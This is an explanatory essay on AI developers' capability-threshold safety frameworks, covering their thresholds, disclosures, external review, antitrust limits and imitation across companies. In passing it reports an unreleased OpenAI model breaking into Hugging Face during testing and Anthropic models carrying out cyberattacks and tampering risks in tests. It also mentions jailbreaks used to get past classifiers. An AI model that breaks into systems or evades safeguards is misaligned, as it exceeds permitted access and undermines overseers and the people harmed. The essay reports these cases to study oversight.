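# Why AI developers publish capability-threshold frameworks, and what they choose to disclose

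## What capability-threshold frameworks are and what developers publish under them

A capability-threshold framework is a published document in which an AI developer describes the dangerous abilities its models might acquire and the protections it will put in place if they do. Companies use titles such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework, and "safety framework" is the general name. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, when no law required it to, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. Critics can cite a safety framework against the company that wrote it, and rivals and attackers can learn something about the company's product from the test results published under it. It is therefore not obvious why companies publish, or what determines how much they reveal.

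The frameworks apply mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. General-purpose models learn from a very wide range of material, and their developers do not choose each ability individually. A model that can explain laboratory methods well to students may also be able to explain them well to someone who wants to grow a pathogen. Developers check for such abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified harmful task or help a person do it.

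A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which the developer says its model needs stronger safeguards. The promise has the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place", and people in the field call it an if-then commitment. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on such a commitment.

### One threshold, from wording to publication

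The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that help counts only if it goes beyond what the same person could have managed with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model that only repeats a textbook therefore stays below the threshold. The baseline also predates today's chatbots, so a developer cannot argue that its model adds nothing just because a rival's chatbot already gives the same help.

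OpenAI cannot test this by asking novices to build a weapon, so it uses proxies. Domain experts write questions on five stages of making a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. Other tests check whether the model can operate tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a refusal would hide the ability. It sets in advance the score that would indicate the model may have reached the threshold. It treats any result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better prompting or tools may later draw out more. If the automated tests are inconclusive, it can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help.

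Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment", so a high score does not settle the matter by itself. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. No step requires the agreement of anyone outside the company. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This practice, called precautionary classification, follows from what the tests can show. A poor score is decent evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a good score on a proxy leaves open whether a real novice would succeed.

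If the finding is High, OpenAI must protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft, and must put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A second internal paper, the Safeguards Report, lists each plausible route to severe harm and the measures that block it. For example, the model might reliably refuse dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, monitors might catch offenders early, or OpenAI might give access only to people it trusts. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

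For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each category, its reasons for deploying and, for a model beyond the High threshold, information about the safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarise this material to protect safety or intellectual property. The public therefore sees the company's account of its internal reports, and the most important part may be a single sentence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, cites one such sentence, in which OpenAI said that versions of its "deep research" system without safeguards were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

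### The three main schemes

OpenAI defines two levels of model capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before a High model is released and while a Critical model is still in development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. Under the 2025 text, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

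Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard as a set of technical and operational protections, and names the thresholds that trigger it separately. The CBRN-3 threshold concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, and a model that reaches it needs ASL-3 protections. Anthropic (2026) keeps its non-binding October 2024 plans for ASL-3 on the page where it logs revisions to the policy. Under these plans, access controls would vary by type of user, and classifiers (smaller models trained to recognise dangerous content) would check questions and answers in real time. Slower monitors would re-examine the traffic afterwards, and a rapid-response process would patch newly found ways around the defences. ASLs are no longer central to the policy. The main chapters of the current version,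 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, and the notes on ASLs are in an appendix.

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk without added protections. According to METR, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow each path. Separate groups of CCLs cover misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

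"ASL-3" names a set of defences, whereas "High" is a claim about what a model can do, so the two are not levels on one scale, although news reports sometimes present them that way. Companies also word the underlying thresholds differently.

### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed capability-threshold frameworks in 2023. Anthropic was the first to adopt one, on 19 September, publicly committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a "beta" Preparedness Framework, under which it graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards. After safeguards, a model had to score medium or below to be deployed, and high or below to be developed further. OpenAI presented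 the framework as one way to meet voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, and encouraged other companies to publish their own.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, agreeing to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks, with an exemption for sensitive information. Four more signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier, undated METR index, covers the other signatories. It lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having no qualifying framework, along with NVIDIA, which has since published one.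 At the time of the index, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

METR finds capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. The Seoul commitments may explain why later companies published frameworks, but not why Anthropic and OpenAI did, because both published theirs before Seoul. In a progress report ahead of the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework as evidence that it was keeping its Seoul promises, although it had published the framework five months before Seoul.

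Both companies have rewritten their rules since. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the second version on 15 April 2025, which dropped the low and medium levels and moved persuasion out of the framework. Some thresholds also became harder to reach, and others easier. In 2023 a model could reach High in biology by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat; the 2025 definition of High mentions only novices and known threats. In cybersecurity, one of the 2023 routes to Critical was the ability to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version lowered that requirement to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

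Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and still called it a "voluntary framework" in the announcement (Anthropic, 2026). It made four smaller revisions by July. The latest version listed in METR's *Published company policies* in mid-November was 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. METR's December 2025 survey lists version 3.0 for Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's position is less settled. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, looked as if it might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier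 AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release. A rewritten Preparedness Framework does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version is still the public one. In that version OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September 2026, apparently without publishing an update.

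### What each kind of document can reveal

A safety framework is only one of the documents that a developer may publish.

| Document | Subject | When it appears | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's thresholds and its response to each | When the developer chooses to adopt or revise it | What the company promises and who decides; little about any particular model |
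| System card (some companies say model card) | One model | Usually at launch | Test results, safeguards and the reasons for release |
| Risk Report (Anthropic) | The overall risk from the company's models | Periodically | The full argument about risk, including models used only inside the company |
| Compliance framework | The developer's legal duties | When the law calls for it | The procedures that the company presents as meeting those duties |

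Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a model that is never released may never get one. Risk Reports can cover such models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on unreleased models and covers one identified only as "Model 2". It breaks the argument about misalignment into numbered claims, gives each a rough probability in words, and separately discusses how the argument might be wrong. It also records changes since the previous report to two of the policy's thresholds and to the scope of redactions. Some disclosures fit no row of the table. For instance, Anthropic's revision log includes an October 2024 list of four instances where the company had fallen short of its own policy, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late.

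Compliance frameworks cover much of the same ground as safety frameworks, in similar words, so the two are easily confused. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets California's and the European Union's requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond the law in places. The compliance document is broader in some respects. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the compliance document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

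Anthropic also has a compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the framework is weaker than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed parts of Calvin's wider case against the company.

Publishing the rules and publishing how a given model fared under them are separate decisions, though people often confuse them. OpenAI's published definition of Critical in cybersecurity disclosed nothing about any product. But when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the definition, it told customers, rivals and potential attackers that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems. It also publicly committed to stronger safeguards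 for that model. A company can easily publish loosely worded rules years before they affect what it does. Publishing results is harder, and the results may be embarrassing. In 2023 OpenAI planned to publish the two together by including a regularly updated scorecard of current risk levels in the framework, while the 2025 version ties disclosure of results to major deployments. METR's count of twelve covers companies that have published rules, and doesn't show how many of them report results, or how fully.

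Four explanations for why developers publish these frameworks have support, and more than one may be true of the same company. The accountability explanation is that developers publish so that outsiders can check whether they keep their promises. The standard-setting explanation is that a company publishes strict rules so that rivals, and eventually governments, will adopt similar ones. The market explanation is that a company publishes to signal to customers, staff and investors that it is more careful than its competitors. The legal explanation is that developers publish because the law requires it, or because they expect that it soon will and want to shape its requirements.

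## The developers' case that publication makes them answerable

Developers mostly explain publication as a way of holding themselves to account. The fullest explanation came in February 2026, when Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and looked back at what it had hoped the 2023 original would achieve. It listed four mechanisms:

- **An internal forcing function.** The policy would compel Anthropic to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models.
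- **A race to the top.** Other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws.
- **More consensus about risk.** When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act.
- **Preparation for government action.** By the time models reached the highest thresholds, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could manage alone.

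Only the forcing function acts on Anthropic itself. The company judged that this mechanism had worked, at least for the safeguards needed so far.

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives two reasons for publishing. It says it shares what it learns "so that society can make well-informed choices" about new risks, and it wants the public, governments and other companies to be able to trust that it follows its own policy. The first aim requires telling people what the models can do, and the second requires telling them what the company did, including where it fell short. OpenAI's promises about publication serve the first aim better, because they cover its models' test results. If an employee reports a breach of the framework, OpenAI promises to investigate and take corrective action, but it does not mention telling the public.

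Anthropic argued in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that governments should require disclosure from the largest developers. People disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and published frameworks and system cards would give policymakers evidence for deciding whether to regulate further. They would also help the public tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones. Anthropic acknowledged that companies could withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful, and argued that a legal duty would prevent this.

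### How the forcing function is meant to work

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post that accompanied the new version, he says a company works hard to have the promised protections ready in time because falling short of its own announced standard would be embarrassing. He stresses that the commitment need not be unbreakable for this to work.

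Much of the pressure he describes comes from inside the company. Once everyone knows that a goal is public and backed by the leadership, anyone whose decision endangers it meets resistance from colleagues and may have to take the matter to senior staff. An unpublished rule with the chief executive's backing could create some of the same pressure, so the case for publication depends on what an outside audience adds.

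In May 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed its ASL-3 safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky writes that since then, when staff have considered exempting a customer from the safeguards or changing how they work, people have often objected that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". The prospect of writing for outside readers therefore affected decisions that those readers would never have seen. This is one insider's recollection, but a private rule would not have had the effect he describes.

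### The argument in four premises

The companies do not set out their reasoning formally. Put as an argument, it runs as follows:

1. Outsiders cannot see what an AI company does internally.
2. If the company publishes a standard in advance, outsiders can check its conduct against it.
3. A visible breach costs the company something, such as embarrassment or lost trust.
4. To avoid that cost, the company behaves more safely than it otherwise would.

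Outsiders generally see little. They can probe a released model for weaknesses, and hundreds of people have done so through Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays them for finding ways around the company's safeguards. They cannot observe models in internal use, or safeguards that the company has switched off for particular users. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, includes a company survey covering internal deployments and whistleblowing policies. Anthropic's own staff see far more than any of these outsiders.

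Secrecy about a developer's conduct weakens the case that publication makes it answerable, because readers need to know both the standard and the conduct to check one against the other. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as the journalist Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's policy had been public throughout, but readers could not have found the gap by studying it. They learned of it from the company's own Risk Report, in which Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

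The standard has also changed. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because three months had left too little time for thorough ones. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, reasoning that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. It activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that the idea had proved hard to define in measurable terms.

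Any of these changes may have been sensible, and the log lets a patient reader work out which rule applied when. But a check puts less pressure on a company that can amend the standard shortly before it has to meet it. Vague wording creates a similar problem. For future capabilities, Anthropic once planned to list the required controls, but it now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company both promises a good argument and decides what counts as one. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually be the judges.

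There is less evidence that breaking a commitment hurts a developer. Some people who follow Anthropic closely took its original policy as a promise. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Some of these readers withdrew their trust when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. It is harder to show that customers or investors reacted.

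The embarrassment also falls on the company that discloses. Anthropic's August report raised its rating of one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after several of its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The new rating and the classifier gap both made headlines. A company that had kept quiet about a similar gap might have avoided embarrassment, at least until someone leaked it. A company therefore has to fear embarrassment only if it is willing to report against its own interest, or if somebody else can expose it. Anthropic's 2025 proposal addresses the second possibility. It would make it unlawful for a developer to lie about complying with its framework, so that existing whistleblower protections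 would cover an employee who reported the lie.

### The classifiers, and what they prove

The best evidence that a published policy can change conduct concerns those same classifiers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required strong resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, in this case with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have achieved its present level of resistance without the policy or something very much like it, and that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy.

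Karnofsky explains why a rule might have been necessary. Inventing a classifier was only part of the job. Engineers also had to build it into the systems that serve customers and keep it cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same protections. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a common goal, only some teams would have made the effort, and the result would have been weak because many things have to go right at once.

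This account is specific and plausible, but it is self-reported, and Karnofsky had worked on the policy for years. Nobody can know what Anthropic would have done had it never published one. Anthropic cites the later use of similar classifiers by some other companies as a sign of its influence, but it may equally be a sign that developers have their own reasons to want such protection. The filtering was expensive, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Amodei listed it among the company's costly choices in his reply to Calvin, and Zvi agrees that the choices on the list came at substantial cost. Amodei acknowledged, however, that a sceptic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort that went into it.

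Karnofsky's account of information security is less favourable. The policy prompted a company-wide effort to reach the ASL-3 security standard, focused on protecting model weights and limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which the company could probably have met without some of the new controls. He worries that the emphasis on weights drew attention from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. A public target can thus push a company to work hard on something that is not the most useful.

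The mechanism worked worst at the highest thresholds. Karnofsky saw no realistic way for Anthropic to meet the expected safeguards in time without pausing development or nearly doing so, so declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. This is a serious problem for the accountability argument. If a company judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold, a heavier penalty gives it more reason to avoid crossing but also more reason to conclude that it hasn't. Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable.

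### Binding rules and public goals

Strong accountability means that someone outside the company can stop it or penalize it when it breaks a rule. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's gives an outsider that power. The law Anthropic proposed in 2025 would go part of the way. Each developer would still write its own framework, but it would have to certify publicly that it was complying, and lying about it would be illegal. Under weak accountability, a company announces goals and reports whether it has met them, and the penalty for missing them is embarrassment.

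Anthropic presents most of its future plans as what it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Since February 2026 its policy has required it to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a dated list of goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic (2026) says it hopes the list will help departments coordinate and encourage other developers to publish their own. It may change the goals, but promises to try not to weaken one just because it cannot meet it. All full-time employees receive the complete Roadmap and the public receives a redacted version, so the Roadmap makes Anthropic more answerable to its staff than to anyone else. Karnofsky expects missed goals to lead to embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews.

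Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the goals that the company has completed, changed or dropped. It keeps their original wording, so a reader can compare each goal with its grade. By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had closed five of its February goals.

| Goal | First target date | Anthropic's verdict | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study how long to retain customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed | Staff finished an internal report on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
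| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed | Two projects began by 2 April; one later deadline moved from 15 May to 30 September |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Completed | On 8 July Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting the goal |
| Outperform the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed early, on 6 October 2026 | An automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons |
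| Check systematically that training follows Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October | Anthropic did less adversarial testing of its safety arguments than it had intended |

The jailbreak goal is the easiest to assess because Anthropic named the test in advance and then reported numbers. It compared its system with human bounty participants on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons outright and took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Outsiders have only Anthropic's summary so far, but the company plans to publish a fuller account.

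Anthropic graded one of its security projects more generously. It had set out to explore what its work would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this goal, but reported that it had put other work ahead of the physical controls. The archive lists the goal as completed. Readers can see the gap between the goal and the result only because Anthropic kept the original wording and mentioned the omission, which is a point in the Roadmap's favour.

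Anthropic changed its goal for updating Claude's Constitution, the document describing how it wants its Claude models to behave, before retiring that goal. It first promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed this to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text, and called the change a clarification. Under the new wording, the 90 days generally begin later. Anthropic also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That may be a good reason to stop, but outsiders cannot verify it.

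Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal on data retention, explaining that other internal processes would create enough pressure to get the work done. If so, the company does not always need a public promise to get difficult safety work done, and the case for the Roadmap depends more on what outsiders learn from it.

### Who judges the result

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy guarantees a full external review of a Risk Report only when the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's officers and governing bodies decide whether those conditions are met. An outside firm will check roughly once a year whether the company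 followed the main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

Williams and Freund think the Roadmap makes the company's progress easier to assess than the old policy did, because the old policy promised demanding future safeguards without defining them. They also value the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining why the company decided to proceed. But they object that readers must take so much of this on trust.

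Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Karnofsky adds that an external reviewer would see highly sensitive information and have the standing to criticise the company in public, while Anthropic could not easily answer without revealing secrets. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. He thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a single company. He would have preferred a lower threshold for compulsory review, and says Anthropic set a high one partly because it lacked time. Williams and Freund answer that if suitable reviewers are scarce, Anthropic could help create them by committing to hire them.

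Anthropic has since agreed to some outside review. In April 2026 it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, to request an external review and approve the reviewers. In October it agreed to give six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR will publish its analysis of risk levels, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as details of model architecture. This answers much of the objection about self-grading, because outsiders will be able to compare Anthropic's public statements with what happens inside the company, although Anthropic remains free to disregard METR's conclusions. METR first proposed such policies, but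 Zvi reports that it has questioned the methods of an Anthropic Risk Report while agreeing that the risk is low.

### What accountability predicts about disclosure

If developers publish mainly to be answerable, they should report results as well as rules, and should cover models in internal use, since outsiders can't learn about those any other way. They should disclose lapses that nobody else was likely to discover. Redactions should hide details that would help an attacker or expose private data, but not those that are merely embarrassing, and a reviewer with full access should be able to confirm this. When a company changes a rule, it should explain the change before it next has to apply the rule.

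The weak form predicts only regular progress reports on goals the company expects to reach, with fuller versions for staff than for the public. Such reports could be sincere and useful inside the company even if outsiders couldn't check the most important claims. The accountability explanation would be much weaker if the public usually learned bad news first from leaks, regulators or victims, or if companies kept publishing their rules but stopped reporting results once the results became awkward.

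## The view that publication sets a standard for rivals

A developer may publish a safety framework mainly to change what its competitors do. Suppose Anthropic's classifiers block every request for help with a biological weapon. Anyone whose request is blocked can try another company's model, and if that model is about as capable and answers freely, the world is hardly safer. One company's safeguards matter most when it has a clear lead, or when the danger comes from inside the company, such as a model that sabotages the company's research.

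Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused to build protections while its competitors pressed ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, meaning that all the companies might be better off if they all took precautions, but each would lose by taking them alone. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

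A published framework can help with part of the problem by making a company's rivals less uncertain about what it will do. A company that would accept a burdensome precaution if its rivals did the same can read their frameworks instead of guessing. It can also learn which dangers they take seriously and which safeguards they consider practical.

Publishing a framework to reassure rivals only works on companies that would like everyone to be more careful. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, publication may spread precautions that are easy to adopt, but it will not bring about a joint pause.

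### Why rivals don't simply sign an agreement

Competition law makes direct agreements risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines US law, where section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall under the stricter "per se" rule, under which courts condemn them without examining their effects. A joint promise to delay new models could count as a restriction of output.

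Felstead applies the law to four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies contract to have their models tested, to tell each other about failures and to pause | Considerable; a court might apply the per se rule |
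| Mutual auditor | Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, and pauses if any company's model fails | Still resembles a joint restriction, but the companies have a better argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

A court might be lenient with an arrangement it had never seen. But the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases, so no single official can promise a company that it is safe from all of them. Felstead thinks the mere possibility of a case may deter useful cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

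Publishing a framework is much closer to voluntary pausing. One company announces its own rules, the others read them, and each decides alone what to do. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat this kind of tacit coordination as a breach of section 1. The legal position would change if companies negotiated the wording or exchanged private assurances. His example is OpenAI's Charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the other project's consent to assist, and that could turn the promise into an agreement.

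Companies can still cooperate in ways that don't limit what they sell. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Several large developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. A joint promise to hold back products is much riskier, but it is what a company afraid of falling behind would most want from its rivals.

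### How the race to the top should work

Anthropic says it wanted its approach to be "exportable", and hoped other companies would draw on it when writing their own. Once one company has published a framework, people can ask its competitors why they haven't, which is a more specific demand than asking them to be cautious. This puts pressure on a competitor only if the people asking matter to it, and it may be able to satisfy them with something much weaker, such as a framework without capability thresholds.

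Staff, officials and outside researchers can then compare what the companies have written. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic's policy does not force its Risk Reports or Roadmaps to be good. He expects the pressure to come from readers, who will compare different companies' reports and notice which are poor. He says the amount of pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI. Comparison is difficult when companies define their thresholds differently.

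Rivals are well placed to make these comparisons, since they understand the tests and have a commercial reason to point out weak ones. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has publicly criticised Anthropic for relying on inadequate evaluations to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research. When Anthropic announced on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, it said that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. METR, which does not sell a competing model, reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey about use of the models provided little evidence about overall risk,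 partly because of its sample size and framing.

A company can respond to such criticism by improving its tests, but it can also change the threshold. Two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy. As Williams and Freund explain, a model met the old threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and a company with such a model had to show how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It now recommends that developers who reach the higher threshold make a strong argument for safety, but it does not promise to make one itself regardless of what others do. The timing does not show that Brown's criticism influenced the change.

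In the last stage of the race, later adopters match or exceed the first company's standard, but they may instead copy only the easy parts. According to METR, all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and include some form of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company to testing that draws out a model's full capabilities. The provisions most likely to delay a product or produce unwelcome results have spread less widely than the rest.

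The first company's experience can also discourage competitors from adopting similar safeguards if they see those safeguards annoy customers or slow research. The race therefore depends on the first company doing reasonably well under its own rules.

### What the timing shows

Anthropic claims some success in setting a standard for rivals. In February 2026 it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind about eight. The order of publication fits Anthropic's account, but Anthropic cites no statement from OpenAI or Google DeepMind about why they published their frameworks.

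The companies also had other reasons to publish. Karnofsky and METR were pitching the idea in 2023, so a company could have taken it from them rather than from Anthropic. OpenAI explained its own decision by citing the aim of informing society and voluntary commitments that predated Anthropic's policy by two months. These explanations do not directly support Anthropic's claim, but they do not rule out imitation either, because companies rarely credit competitors. Google DeepMind's timing is particularly hard to interpret because it published in the same month as the Seoul summit.

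For the later frameworks, the Seoul summit probably explains why companies published better than imitation does. METR's first survey, in August 2024, studied three policies. By December 2025 there were twelve, all from companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. If imitation alone had been enough, at least a few companies that never signed would probably have published frameworks too. Signing didn't guarantee publication, since several signatories had published nothing that METR counted.

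The wording is better evidence of imitation than the dates are. In the extracts METR collected, Microsoft grades risk as low, medium, high or critical, the same four grades OpenAI used in 2023. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". These similarities suggest that the people drafting later frameworks had read the earlier ones, although they could also have worked from common advice. Williams and Freund say that many companies based their frameworks on Anthropic's, but the similarities suggest that some drew on OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's.

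The Seoul summit and imitation may not be entirely separate causes. When governments at the summit asked companies to publish frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI already had them, so officials could point to working examples. Anthropic says that early frameworks also helped inform later laws. Anthropic published first and others followed, but we can't tell from the timing how many would have published anyway.

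### Anthropic's promise to match its rivals

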